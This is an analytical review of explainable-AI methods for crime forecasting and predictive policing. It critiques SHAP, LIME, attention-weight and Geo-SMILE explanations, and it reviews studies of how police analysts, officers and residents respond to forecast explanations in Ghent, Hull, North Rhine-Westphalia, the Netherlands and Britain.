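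Four cells are too few to show how often the methods disagree. The comparison also can't show which method was right, because nobody knows what the correct credits were. Khalfa and colleagues favour SHAP for its mathematical properties, such as credits that add up to the forecast. Those properties are advantages, but they only guarantee that the credits are consistent, not that they give a useful reason for the forecast.

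For example, SHAP gave humidity the largest negative contribution in three of the four cells, and LIME gave it none. Weather data usually consist of one reading for the whole city. If that was true in Ghent, every cell had the same humidity that week, so humidity does little to explain why police should go to one street instead of another. It appears in the explanation because SHAP was comparing the forecast with an average over many weeks. Comparing the cell only with other cells in the same week would remove humidity from the explanation and leave the reasons a patrol commander needs.

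### Attention inside the model

Some neural networks contain numbers that look like ready-made explanations. An attention mechanism gives each piece of information a weight, with the weights usually adding up to 1, and combines the pieces by weight. For a crime map, the weights seem to show which past days or neighbouring areas the network drew on.

Rayhan and Hashem (2020), in *AIST*, built a crime model for Chicago around this idea. One part of the network weighs past crime in an area and its neighbours, and another weighs outside information such as taxi traffic and the types of places nearby. Three more parts track recent, daily and weekly trends, and a final set of weights combines them. To explain a forecast, a reader works backwards through the weights. The final set shows whether a recent or a recurring trend mattered most, the set before it shows which time steps mattered within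 that trend, and the earliest sets show which areas and features mattered at those times.

Critics object that attention weights need not show which inputs drove the output. Suppose a network gives one neighbouring area a weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.1, but the signals from the two areas are 1 and 20. The first area adds 0.9 to the result and the second adds 2, so the area with the smaller weight matters more. If both signals were 5, swapping the weights would leave the result unchanged but reverse which area appears more important.

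Networks that read events in sequence pose a further difficulty. When such a network assigns a weight to last Tuesday, its internal record of Tuesday already includes some information from Sunday and Monday. Rayhan and Hashem criticize two earlier crime models for this, and add that those models spread their weights over too many time steps for the weights to mean much.

They reply that attention can be a faithful explanation if the network has the right structure. In AIST, the input at each time step is a summary that a reader can trace back to particular areas and features. Its attention to past time steps is sparse, so only a few get any weight. They designed the network to meet published conditions for treating attention as faithful, and report that their experiments confirmed it. They also share Rudin's objection to separate explanations.

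The reply deals better with the number of weights than with the mixing of days, because AIST's three trend networks also process events in sequence, so their records of one day can still contain information from earlier days. The weights also describe whole community areas of Chicago, which are too large to guide a patrol.

### What agreement with an expert proves

Nobody knows how much credit each input to a real crime model should get, so some researchers compare explanations with an expert's opinion. *Geo-SMILE* (Mohammadi and Aslansefat, 2026) did this in November 2026 for Hull, England. Its XGBoost model forecast next month's crime in 168 small census areas from 30 inputs and each area's map coordinates, with an average error of 4.83 crimes per area per month. Before any explanations were computed, an expert named the ten inputs most relevant to next month's crime and outlined the parts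 of Hull most informative about crime patterns.

Geo-SMILE is related to LIME and has two parts. The first replaces random selections of the inputs with their median values and records how the average forecast changes. The second changes the coordinates of between five and ten areas, so that the model treats them as if they were elsewhere in the city, and keeps the other inputs the same. Each part does this 4,000 times and fits a linear formula to the results.

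Seven of the ten highest-ranked inputs were on the expert's list. A random ranking would match about three, and would match seven or more about once in 200 attempts. Of the 20 areas where moving the coordinates mattered most, 16 lay in places the expert had outlined, compared with about seven expected by chance.

The result is encouraging, but the expert chose inputs that are relevant to crime and was not describing what this model had learned. A high score could mean that the model relies on sensible inputs and that Geo-SMILE reports them correctly. However, a method that ignored the model and always printed the expert's list would score even higher, ten out of ten. If a model relied on inputs irrelevant to crime, an accurate explanation would score badly, even though that is when police most need one.

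The match on the map is harder to interpret. The model was as accurate without the coordinates as with them (the share of variation explained was 0.8957 and 0.8952), so its use of location does not improve its forecasts. The areas might also match just because the most sensitive ones have the most crime, and an expert would outline those anyway. In a count model of this type, inputs tend to raise or lower a forecast by a percentage, so moving an area with 100 crimes a month changes the total far more than moving one with five. Mohammadi and Aslansefat compare their match only with chance. Comparing it with a list of the 20 areas with the most crime would help to show whether the amount of crime explains it.

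Their better evidence concerns the model itself. They set aside some of the altered data and checked how well each linear formula reproduced the model's response to it. The formulas captured about 91% of the variation in the model's response, both on this data and on the rest. A simple stand-in doesn't always match a model this closely. In *Accuracy, Fairness, and Interpretability of Machine Learning Criminal Recidivism Models* (2022), a stand-in for a model of reoffending captured only 38%, and the paper rejects it as a poor explainer.

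The 91% measures how well the formulas track the average forecast for all of Hull, and an explanation for a single area could be much worse. The choice of model also helped, because Mohammadi and Aslansefat screened ten models partly on how well a linear formula could approximate them. Two of the neural networks did badly on this, so a police force that had already bought one of them could not expect the same result.

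### When credit is arbitrary

Crime models have many inputs that rise and fall together. The Hull model uses crime from one, two and three months ago, as well as averages over three and six months. The Ghent model has 20 inputs on past burglaries, and for eight types of place it includes both the density of such places and the distance to the nearest one.

Suppose two inputs, burglaries last month and burglaries in the last three months, are either both high or both low in every cell. When both are high, the forecast is 0.25, and otherwise it is 0.05. Three models could produce exactly these forecasts:

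| How the model works | Credit to last month | Credit to last three months |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only last month | 0.20 | 0 |
| Uses only the last three months | 0 | 0.20 |
| Uses both equally | 0.10 | 0.10 |

No test on real cells could distinguish the models, and which one a police force gets may depend on chance in training. Depending on the model, an officer would be told that the problem is new, that it has lasted for months, or a bit of both, and each explanation would be faithful to its model.

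Changing the version of SHAP replaces this problem with another. Some versions fill in a missing input with values that are realistic given the other inputs. In this example, these versions would split the credit equally for all three models, which is more consistent but gives credit to an input that the first model never uses. An auditor checking whether a model uses a forbidden input needs a version that credits only the inputs the model uses.

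*Disentangling the impacts of collective mobility of residents and non-residents*, another study of burglary with XGBoost and SHAP, describes XGBoost as handling correlated inputs well. That is a fair description of the forecasts, which are the same in all three rows, but the credits still differ. Mohammadi and Aslansefat cite geoscience research in which equally accurate models with correlated inputs gave widely varying credits.

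A simple remedy is to add up the credits of related inputs before reporting them. In all three models, past burglaries then have a total credit of 0.20. Grouping might also change the main finding from Ghent. Khalfa and colleagues conclude that the built environment contributes most there and that, among inputs that change over time, only the long-term burglary trend matters much. They acknowledge that correlated inputs can dilute each other's importance in the permutation test. Because past burglaries are divided among 20 inputs, each one could rank low even if together they mattered more than street connectivity. Ranking groups of inputs would show whether this happened.

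Neighbouring cells cause the same problem. A burglary 10 metres outside a cell counts towards "crime nearby", but if the analyst had drawn the grid slightly further east, it would have counted towards "crime in this cell". The explanation therefore changes with the position of the grid.

Neighbouring cells also share data. The Ghent figures on residents existed only for whole neighbourhoods, so the researchers spread them over the cells in proportion to area. A map of the credit for ethnic diversity could therefore show smooth patches that come from this method. Mohammadi and Aslansefat warn that unstable credits can look like meaningful geographic patterns when mapped.

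### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

*To trust or not to trust an explanation* (Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi, 2021) found little agreement on how to measure the quality of explanations. Four kinds of test are practical for a crime model, and each can fail differently.

The most direct way to test an explanation is to remove the inputs it names. If it gives three reasons for a cell's high score, an analyst can replace those three inputs with typical values, run the model again, and compare the drop in the score with the drop from replacing three random inputs. If the named inputs matter no more than random ones, the explanation is wrong. An analyst can test attention weights in the same way, by changing them and checking whether the forecast changes.

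Removing inputs can create impossible places, such as a city-centre cell with no roads, and a model's response to those may mean little. Some analysts avoid this by retraining the model without the input, but that tests whether a new model can do without the input rather than how the original model used it. In the example with two burglary counts, if a model that used only last month's figure were retrained without it, the new model would switch to the three-month figure and produce the same forecasts. The analyst might wrongly conclude that last month's burglaries had never mattered to the original model.

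Repeating the work with a different random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, tests whether the explanations depend on chance. Mohammadi and Aslansefat repeated their explanations with five seeds and found small differences in the credits. When they added a neighbouring area on each side of Hull in turn, at least 19 of the 20 most sensitive areas stayed the same. They did not retrain the Hull model in either check. Retraining it with new seeds would be a harder test, and closer to what happens when a police force updates its model every month.

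*Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring* (Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit, 2025) found that SHAP and LIME explanations were significantly less stable for lending models trained to account for the cost of each mistake, above all when one outcome was rare. A police force might train a model in a similar way, by counting a missed shooting as worse than a missed theft, so its explanations may well be unstable too. Its data would also be very uneven. In Ghent, only 1.5% of the training cases had a burglary. An explanation that changes after retraining isn't necessarily unfaithful, since the new model may use different inputs, but police should not present it as a fact about the street.

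A simple way to check an explanation is to compare it with one from another method. *Using Explainable AI to Cross-Validate Socio-economic Disparities Among Covid-19 Patient Mortality* (2023) measures the share of inputs to which SHAP and LIME give the same sign. Two methods that assigned signs at random would agree on about half the inputs, so 60% would be a poor result. The score also weights all inputs equally, and for a patrol briefing it would make more sense to compare only the few most influential ones. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence, because SHAP and LIME both run the model on altered grid cells and can both go wrong when those cells are unrealistic.

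Only the last test has a known right answer. The analyst invents a rule, for example that burglaries add two points and a bar adds one, and applies the explanation method to it as if it were a black box. The credit given to each input should reflect its points, and an input the rule doesn't use should get none. The analyst can then make the test harder by adding correlated inputs and spillover between cells, as Reinhart and Greenhouse did with their simulated crimes. It is safer to explain the rule than a model trained on data from it, because if the model has learned the rule badly, a faithful explanation will look wrong.

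A method that fails on an invented rule with three inputs shouldn't be used in a briefing, though passing that test doesn't rule out failure on a forest of 500 trees. Mohammadi and Aslansefat leave tests with known responses to future research. Until someone runs them, the seven matches in Hull show that Geo-SMILE's list looks sensible to one expert, but the model may work differently.

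## How analysts and officers respond to explanations

An explanation can describe a model faithfully without helping the analyst or officer who reads it. Researchers studying police users have looked for three kinds of help, and it is easy to mistake success with one for success with another.

Understanding a forecast means being able to say how the model reached it. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people to rate their trust on a scale. Reliance is behaviour, such as sending a patrol because of the forecast. Each can occur without the others. An analyst who understands that a cell's score comes from two burglaries recorded at the wrong address should trust the score less, and an officer under orders may patrol a cell without trusting the forecast.

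A police force needs its staff to rely on good forecasts and reject bad ones. *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer, 2025) calls reliance appropriate when officers neither stubbornly reject AI recommendations nor complacently accept them. Suppose that six out of ten recommendations are right. An officer who follows all ten gets six right, even if an explanation makes the officer more confident about them all. To improve on that, explanations must help the officer tell the right recommendations from the wrong ones.

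It is hard to tell whether a hot spot forecast was right. A flagged box in Southwest Los Angeles had only about a 1% chance of a forecast crime per shift, so a quiet shift was almost no evidence against the forecast. A fair test would compare the flagged places with those the officer would have chosen instead. If burglaries occur on 2% of shifts in the flagged places and on 1% in the officer's own choices, following the forecast is the better policy, even though 98% of shifts in the flagged places pass without a burglary. The main studies of police users relied on interviews, observation and invented tasks, and did not make this comparison.

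### A question-and-answer tool for burglary forecasts

In the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, a police team called SKALA forecasts the risk of burglary in each residential quarter. At the start of every week it sends the forecasts to regional police agencies, where analysts evaluate and forward them to operational units, and patrol officers receive them last. The forecasts come without explanations. In *Dialogue-based XAI for predictive policing*, Beer, Mindlin and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that might supply them. The analyst picks a quarter on a map and then a question from a fixed list, such as which inputs mattered most. The software answers in templated sentences, using LIME, counterfactuals and similar methods.

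A researcher watched four analysts in three police units work through the week's forecasts and interviewed them. A few weeks later, the researcher returned and let each analyst use the tool for about an hour, with no set task.

The tool explained a stand-in for SKALA's model, because compliance rules kept the researchers from using the original. They trained the stand-in on historical data and the risk labels that SKALA's model had produced. They also cut the 120 inputs to ten by testing how strongly each one, taken alone, was related to the labels. The stand-in often disagreed with the original. In some regions it had a recall of 0.25 and a precision of 0.63, so for every 100 quarters that SKALA's model flagged, the stand-in would have flagged about 40, of which 25 were among the 100. In other regions it had a recall of 0.51 and a precision of 0.22, so it would have flagged about 230, of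 which 51 were among the 100.

So in the cautious regions, the stand-in predicted no risk in three-quarters of the places that SKALA flagged. An analyst who asked why SKALA had flagged one of these places would have received reasons for the opposite forecast. Beer and colleagues accept that their results depend on how well the stand-in matches the real model. They think the analysts would have the same trouble with the real model's inputs, but are less sure about its counterfactuals.

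The analysts had trouble with the inputs because these were statistical summaries of past offences, such as how concentrated offences were within a certain radius and period, how much activity varied over time, or the average gap between offences. They called this language too scientific. They also could not understand one of the set questions, which asked for the group of inputs that predicted the result with the greatest certainty. Some analysts could not make sense of the counterfactuals even when the wording was not a problem.

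Their overall impression was still positive, partly because the tool showed them crime counts and social data they had not been able to see before. Two of the four said they now understood the model better. The third took the tool as confirmation that the model was hard to explain in lay terms, and the fourth could not connect the tool with their own idea of how SKALA made forecasts.

### The explanation an analyst wanted

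The analysts asked for information they could use in their work, including the times and types of the offences, the season, and why a particular quarter was not on the list. One analyst's example of an ideal explanation was that a quarter is unimportant because its residents have little money, so "they can't afford watches and that's why they don't get burgled".

The stand-in's ten inputs could not support that explanation, although it is easy to follow and sounds like something a detective might say. The inputs generally described the timing and location of past offences, not what residents could afford. The explanation also gives a reason why burglars stay away, which no forecast can establish. If poorer residents report fewer burglaries, as some survey research suggests, anyone who accepted the story about watches would be mistaking missing reports for a choice made by burglars.

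Putting explanations into words that analysts already use could solve part of the problem. "Three burglaries within 400 metres in the past ten days, which is unusual here" gives much the same information as a measure of concentration within a radius and a period. It doesn't explain why the burglars came, which the analyst would probably want to know. Beer and colleagues suggest that explanations would be easier to understand as a meaningful narrative. That is probably true, but a narrative usually needs a cause, and the model does not contain one.

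Other police staff seem to have similar priorities. Herrewijnen, Loerakker and colleagues (2024), in *Requirements and Attitudes towards Explainable AI in Law Enforcement*, studied Dutch police employees who use a text classifier, a program that sorts documents into categories. The employees cared a great deal about whether explanations were usable and useful, and less about whether they could interpret or understand the model. But sorting documents has lower stakes than choosing where to patrol, and users can check the classifier's work by reading the document. Analysts can't check a forecast that way, so they may need to understand a crime model better than they want to.

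General attitudes toward AI also vary. *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement* (2025) contrasts the positive attitudes that Herrewijnen and her co-authors found with the mixed views of police officers in an earlier study by Dempsey and others. It adds that little is known about what users in law enforcement think of AI help with everyday tasks.

### Why exposed doubt unsettles a chain of command

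Beer and colleagues also noticed an effect on the organisation, which they explain with the sociological concept of uncertainty absorption. Large organisations split a decision into parts. One unit weighs incomplete information, reaches a conclusion and takes responsibility for it, then passes on the conclusion without the information. This simplifies the work of everyone who uses the conclusion later, because they don't have to weigh the same doubts again.

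SKALA gives the analyst a map of risk areas, but information about how uncertain each one is stays in the model and with the team that built it. An explanation tool shows the analyst what each forecast is based on. Suppose she learns that a neighborhood is on the map mostly because of two burglaries a week apart. Her superiors can ask why she passed on such weak evidence if she forwards the forecast and the patrol finds nothing, or why she overruled the model if she holds it back and a burglary follows. Before the tool was introduced, she could have answered both questions by saying that SKALA had flagged the area.

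It can still be right to show analysts the basis for a forecast, since the doubt exists whether or not they see it. But a police force that introduces such a tool also has to decide who may act on the doubt and who answers for the result. In North Rhine-Westphalia this remains a prediction, because the study did not measure whether the tool changed what analysts forwarded or where patrols went. The study also presents its findings as preliminary. Four of its eight authors work for the state office that runs SKALA, and that office suggested testing the tool on analysts rather than patrol officers.

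### Advice that matches an officer's own judgment

Two well-known biases could stop people from using an explanation properly. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice without looking for other evidence, or despite evidence that contradicts it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to accept information that supports what one already thinks and discount the rest. When a system's prediction differs from an experienced officer's judgment, automation bias leads the officer to accept the prediction too easily, while confirmation bias leads the officer to dismiss it.

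Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), tested which habit prevails among Dutch police. They invited about 400 officers, and 124 completed at least one of three written scenarios about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, the suspects were fleeing, and a mock AI system recommended one of two locations where the officer could help seal off the area. The officer then chose a location and answered several questions about their trust in the recommendation, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

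The researchers randomly varied whether the recommended location matched or contradicted what officers would normally think, as established in earlier interviews. For the robbery, officers would expect the location near the motorway, because robbers of cash machines usually escape in fast cars. The researchers also randomly varied whether the recommendation came with a one-sentence reason. They wrote these reasons by hand, with help from police officers, and did not use an explanation method such as SHAP or LIME.

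The 294 completed scenarios gave these average trust ratings:

| Recommendation | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted the expected judgment | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Matched the expected judgment | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Recommendations that matched the officers' judgment raised trust by 0.38 points, an effect that chance is unlikely to explain (p = .003). Giving reasons for a recommendation raised trust by 0.13 points, which could easily be chance (p = .328). Each extra point of trust went with about 28% higher odds that an officer would follow the recommendation, although the margin of error runs from almost nothing to about 62%.

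Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias and trust only advice that confirms what they already thought. The ratings don't support the word "only", because even advice that contradicted the officers' judgment and came with no reason scored 4.73, above the middle of the scale.

The effect of explanations is also uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.13 points to a gain of 0.40, which would be as large as the estimated effect of agreement. The two estimates differ by 0.24, with a standard error of about 0.18, so the experiment does not establish that agreement matters more than a good reason. It does show that one sentence of explanation is unlikely to change an officer's opinion of a system very much.

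In the table, reasons made no difference to officers' trust in advice they already agreed with, perhaps because they already knew things like "robbers often flee via the motorway". For advice they disagreed with, trust was 0.25 points higher with a reason. The difference between these two effects was not statistically significant (p = .42), so a larger study would have to confirm it. If the difference is real, reasons have the most influence when officers' own judgment would otherwise protect them from a bad recommendation.

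### When agreement is a good reason for trust

It can be sensible to trust advice more when it matches one's own judgment, because agreement can be evidence that the advice is right. If an officer picks the right one of two locations 70% of the time, and a system does equally well but makes its mistakes independently, both are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time. When they agree, they are therefore right in 49 cases out of 58, or 84%. When they disagree, the system is right only half the time.

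An officer who refused to follow a system known to be more accurate would be biased. If the system were right 80% of the time and the officer 60%, the system would be right in about 73% of their disagreements, so a well-informed officer should usually follow it, even when its advice seemed strange. The officers in the experiment had no record of the program's past accuracy, so they could not tell whether it was more accurate than they were. Their ratings are consistent with confirmation bias, but also with a reasonable response to an unfamiliar program.

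Selten and colleagues also conclude that officers can correct faulty systems because they don't follow recommendations blindly. But they warn that officers won't correct errors that match their own prejudices, and may reject fairer advice because of those prejudices. The experiment can't show how often either would happen, because its scenarios had no single correct location. Rejecting a recommendation counted as disagreement, whether or not the officer would have caught the suspect.

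The result may also have little bearing on hot spots. The officers had all trained for escapes of this kind and had only two places to choose from. Few officers would have an equally firm opinion about which 20 of a division's several thousand cells will have a burglary tonight. When officers' own judgment is weak, a system's agreement with it should matter less, and the system's reasons or track record might matter more.

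### More trust without better decisions

*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues, 2025) used a task closer to patrol planning. Participants chose hot spots for police patrols, first alone and then after seeing an AI assistant's choice. Twelve were retired Dutch police officers, and 180 were people without police experience, recruited online. Each person completed eight rounds with either no explanation, a text explanation, a visual one, or both.

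The explanations followed a template that gave the main reason for the choice, a confidence score, possible unknowns, the percentage contributed by each of three factors, a similar past case and a note on the weather. Participants also read invented investigation notes, which specified how long they had worked in the area and pointed to a likely hot spot.

Retired officers who saw text and visuals together reported an average trust of 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the other formats, but they did not make better decisions. The officers picked the correct hot spot in about four of the eight rounds, and no format stood out on any measure of appropriate trust.

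The difference in trust was measured in only twelve officers, an average of three for each of the four formats. Mehrotra and colleagues report no significance test for this group, although they later call the increase significant. Among the 180 members of the public, the format had no detectable effect on trust (p = .479), but they rated explanations that included visuals as more useful than no explanation. The test behind that result appears to treat the 1,440 ratings from these 180 people as independent, so it overstates the certainty.

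### Could the explanations have exposed a wrong forecast?

An explanation can improve decisions only if it looks different when the forecast is wrong. It might show that a score depended on burglaries by someone police arrested last week, or on a car park that no longer exists. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that nobody can prove a hot spot correct in real life, so instead of using real outcomes, they decided in advance which rounds the assistant would get right.

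In their plan, the assistant is correct in four rounds and wrong in four. The plan also rates the assistant's expertise in each round as high or low, depending on the location data supposedly available. This rating did not predict whether the assistant was right, because it was right in two of the four rounds at each level. If the confidence scores followed the rating, paying careful attention to them would not have helped participants tell when the assistant was right. Nothing in the published template depended on whether the assistant was right.

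The investigation notes were more informative. In the four rounds where the plan rated the participant's own expertise as high, the notes always pointed to the correct hot spot. In the other four, they did so once. The plan therefore implies these results for someone who followed a simple rule:

| Rule | Correct rounds out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Always accept the assistant's choice | 4 |
| Always follow the notes | 5 |
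| Follow the notes when one's own expertise is high, otherwise accept the assistant's choice | 6 |

The retired officers averaged four, the same score as accepting every recommendation would have earned, and the public averaged three. Participants could not have learned the best rule through practice, because they saw their score only at the end.

So the explanations could hardly have helped anyone spot the wrong forecasts, and their failure to help is weak evidence about explanations that contain real clues. If the officers' higher trust was not due to chance, the study is more useful as a warning that a polished display can make police more confident in a system without showing them when it fails.

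Two of the study's four measures could not have detected appropriate reliance, because they count only how often people agreed with the assistant or switched to its choice. Four of the eight recommendations were wrong, so someone who accepted them all would have a perfect agreement score despite getting half the answers wrong.

The written comments provide some evidence of both biases. Half of the retired officers said that they reasoned for themselves before looking at the assistant's recommendation, and some appreciated it when it matched their own view. Twelve members of the public said that when an explanation was hard to follow, they accepted the assistant's choice because checking it was too much work. One had read that the military controlled the area and decided that the assistant should judge it because a police officer could not. The extra detail led these people to stop evaluating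 the recommendation themselves. A retired officer, however, responded to similar information by noting that a nearby military unit would make a joint operation necessary.

### Intelligence officers who replaced the forecasts

Experiments last an hour or less, but people may treat a system differently after working with it for years. For *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva (2021) spent 31 months following the Dutch intelligence officers who worked with CAS. The study shows step by step how these officers came to rely on their own judgment, and how much the lack of an explanation contributed.

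At first, the intelligence officers clicked through 168 time slots each week, copied all the forecasts into a document and sent it to police managers, who found it too long and largely ignored it. The managers wanted to know the reasons for a forecast and what to do about it.

The intelligence officers therefore asked the data scientists for a tool that would show the reasons for each forecast. One said that even the top three inputs would help. Another said that his advice would depend on the reason. He would suggest patrols if a square was red because of past burglaries, but if it was red because wealthy people lived there, he would suggest warning residents to improve their locks. The data scientists showed them the list of variables but said that the algorithm did not easily show the reasons for a particular forecast.

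Waardenburg and her co-authors treat this as a barrier that nobody could have crossed, because learning algorithms are opaque. For CAS, a logistic regression, that is wrong. The version in use at the time had 47 predictive inputs, 28 about crime and 19 about the population, and each one added its own separate amount to a square's log-odds:

contribution = weight × (value in this square − average value)

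Software could have sorted the 47 contributions and printed the top three, and it could have added up the 28 for crime and the 19 for population separately. If the totals were 1.4 and 0.3, the officer would have known that the square was red mainly because of past crime. The two totals would have given him much of what he asked for. Neither they nor the top three would have shown what caused the burglaries, and correlated inputs could have made the top three unstable.

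Without these figures, the intelligence officers searched the police databases for their own explanations of the forecasts, and some of what they found was valuable. When residents came home to a burgled house, the report might give the time of the crime as between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. The officers worked out that CAS probably used the start of that period, which would explain why it so often forecast burglaries in the morning. The data scientists rejected their proposal for a different calculation. An explanation of the score would not have revealed this error, because the model would have been accurately reproducing a pattern in badly coded times.

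Other changes are harder to defend. The intelligence officers cut the weekly list from about 28 time slots to five and from about 56 locations to two. They deleted burglary forecasts for places with no burglary in the previous week, and added details such as possible suspects or a nearby centre for former prisoners. Dropping every place after one week without a burglary would remove many chronic hot spots, and in Southwest Los Angeles, focusing on recent clusters had caught less crime than the model did.

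The intelligence officers eventually had a spreadsheet tool built that sorted past crime reports but made no forecasts. They used it to find problems, and checked CAS mainly to see whether its predictions matched. This looks like confirmation bias, though it could also be a sensible use of a second opinion. They then gave managers a single slide with a recommendation and no sources. The managers usually followed the recommendation and never noticed that it was no longer based on the algorithm.

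Here the intelligence officers removed the uncertainty before advice reached the managers, much as SKALA's model does in North Rhine-Westphalia. This suited managers who wanted short, clear advice, several of whom had looked at their phones while the officers explained the details. But it left the managers with a false idea of what worked. When burglaries in the area fell by 47% in a year, the station won an award, and the managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm. The fall could have come from the forecasts, the intelligence officers' changes to them, or something unrelated, such as burglars moving to other kinds of crime. Nobody compared the original forecasts with the replacements, so it is impossible to say whether the officers were right to abandon CAS.

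### How much room officers have to disagree

Amsterdam's police could set a forecast aside because their organisation allowed it. In 2021, Meijer, Lorenz and Wessels compared predictive policing in Amsterdam and Berlin and found that the two forces had organised it differently. Mehrotra and colleagues summarise the results as an "algorithmic cage" in Berlin, with more control from above, and an "algorithmic colleague" in Amsterdam, which left room for professional judgment. Selten and colleagues add that it was harder for German officers to depart from a recommendation, while Dutch officers saw the system as an aid.

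The same explanation would therefore have different effects in the two cities. If it showed that a forecast depended on an outdated record, an officer in Amsterdam could send the patrol elsewhere. An officer in Berlin might understand the problem and still have to follow the forecast, unless a superior agreed to change it. A survey of trust would miss this difference, because the Berlin officer could rate the forecast as untrustworthy and still patrol the area.

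Letting officers disagree with a forecast helps only when their judgment is better than the forecast in the cases where they differ. Mehrotra and colleagues recommend preserving officers' discretion, although the retired officers in their own experiment would have done just as well by accepting every recommendation. A police force could test whether discretion helps by recording the original forecast, the officer's decision and the reason for it, then checking the forecast and the decision against later crime.

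## What residents, courts and auditors are owed

An Amsterdam officer who distrusted a forecast could send the patrol elsewhere. Residents of the flagged area have no such choice and may not know that a forecast influenced the patrols. They might want the police to explain how the model made the forecast, justify acting on it, and give them a practical way to contest it. Police who fully explain a forecast may still owe residents a justification and a way to contest it.

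### One flagged neighbourhood

Suppose police flag every cell with at least ten recorded thefts from vehicles in the past year, and send extra patrols there in the evening. One cell has 14. When a resident asks why it was flagged, the police answer that their database holds 14 thefts for the cell and the threshold is ten. That answer explains the forecast completely and faithfully.

A correct prediction that thefts will occur on a street doesn't by itself justify police patrols there. The thefts may happen at 3 a.m., hours after the officers have left, or the officers may spend their evenings stopping teenagers who have nothing to do with the thefts. The police would need evidence that the patrols prevent thefts, and that this benefit outweighs the harm of the stops and the time taken from other streets.

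The answer doesn't help the resident contest the forecast either. Suppose six of the thefts took place in a supermarket car park across the road, and the mapping software put them on the wrong side. The correct count would be eight, so the cell should not be on the list. The resident can't discover this from the total. She would have to see the individual incidents and find someone with a duty to consider her objection and the power to correct the record.

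What she needs depends on what she disputes:

| What she disputes | What she needs to see | Who could put it right |
|---|---|---|
| The location of six thefts | The incidents recorded for the cell | Police records staff |
| The threshold of ten | The method, and its accuracy on later data | The analyst or developer |
| The evening patrols | Patrol hours, stops and their results | The commander or an oversight body |
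| A stop of her own | The facts the officer had at the time | A court or complaints body |

A person can sometimes contest a result without an explanation of it. *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (Vagle, 2026) describes the case of Angela Lipps, whom officers arrested in Tennessee in July 2025 after face-recognition software linked her to a bank fraud in North Dakota. The police did not know how the software had matched her. Lipps didn't need to know either, because she had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. She still spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges on 24 December.

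A forecast about a street is harder to rebut than an accusation against a person. Residents cannot disprove it with an alibi, a night without crime, or proof that everyone who lives there is innocent. They can dispute only the records, the method or the use of the forecast, and the police hold most of the information needed to do so.

### When any explanation raises trust

Explanations can change how people feel about a police system. In *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025), Nieuwenhuizen and co-authors ran two survey experiments with a mock version of a tool that the Dutch police use. The tool, which is unrelated to patrols, assesses reports of online trade fraud, such as fake web shops, and may advise people not to file a report, according to Utrecht University's *Increasing trust in the police*.

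The first experiment had 717 participants. Some read an explanation of how the algorithm works, some read the reasons for the particular recommendation, and some read both. Each version increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The second experiment, with 1,005 participants, tested specific instructions for getting the outcome a person wanted. The researchers conclude that explanations in any form strengthen trust, possibly because people see that the government has made an effort.

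Utrecht University reports that in the first study, giving reasons for the specific decision had a substantial effect, while explaining the procedure had only a small one. If the same holds for patrols, residents would find it more convincing to hear that there were 14 thefts against a threshold of ten than to hear how the forecasting method works.

But if good and bad explanations both raise trust, a police force can't tell from a rise in trust whether its explanation is good. Even a reassuring reply would leave the car-park error in the database. People may also follow a recommendation because they don't want to check it, as some lay participants did in Mehrotra and colleagues' hot spot experiment.

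The fraud tool shows how a persuasive explanation could keep real victims from reporting crimes. Before Nieuwenhuizen rewrote the tool's explanations, 72% of people who received advice not to file a report filed one anyway. In the experiment, when the advice came with specific reasons, 9.4% did. The two figures are hard to compare because the first comes from real users who believed someone had cheated them and the second from people responding to a mock system. Still, suppose the new explanations did reduce filing that much, and that 50 of every 1,000 people advised against filing were real victims. If victims were as easy to persuade as everyone else, the number who filed would fall from 36 to about 5, and 31 fewer crimes would enter the police database.

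Specific reasons might prevent some of this loss. One of the new explanations is that the police system lists the web shop as trustworthy, so a customer who has paid that shop and received nothing knows exactly what to dispute. Researchers could test whether explanations help in this way by making some recommendations wrong on purpose and measuring whether trust in those falls, as it should if the explanations are good.

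### Officers, algorithms and public opinion

*Artificial fairness?* (Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues, 2021) tested a situation much closer to hot spot policing. Each of 642 people in the UK read one short story about a police decision. In some stories, an inspector sent officers to a crime hot spot for more proactive policing, such as stops and searches, which left fewer officers elsewhere. In others, a sergeant stopped and searched suspicious men. The decision was based on either the officer's own knowledge or an algorithm, and it either succeeded or failed.

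The source of the decision made no difference to trust in the stop and search, but it made a large difference for the hot spot. On a scale where zero is about average, trust in the hot spot decision was 0.19 when the inspector relied on experience and −0.41 when the inspector used an algorithm, a gap of roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation. Participants trusted an algorithmic decision that cut crime by 16% (−0.19) no more than an inspector's decision that achieved nothing (−0.04).

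Hobson and colleagues suggest that the British public may know about human bias in stop and search, and may regard decisions about whole areas as more serious, but their experiment tested neither idea. They also overstate their results when they say in their summary that algorithmic decisions seemed less fair. Averaged over both stories, the difference in perceived fairness could easily be due to chance (p = .242). Participants rated the algorithm as less fair than the inspector in the hot spot story, but slightly fairer than the sergeant in the search story.

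None of the stories gave the algorithm's reasons, so the experiment can't show whether an explanation would have closed the gap. It also treated the algorithm and the officer as alternatives, whereas British police would probably combine the two. Only 29 participants were Black and 57 were Asian, too few to reliably measure opinion in the groups that stop and search affects most.

Participants who read about an algorithm that worked supported police algorithms more than those who read about one that failed (0.22 against −0.03). But a police force can announce that crime fell after it bought software without knowing whether the software contributed to the drop, as the award-winning Dutch station did.

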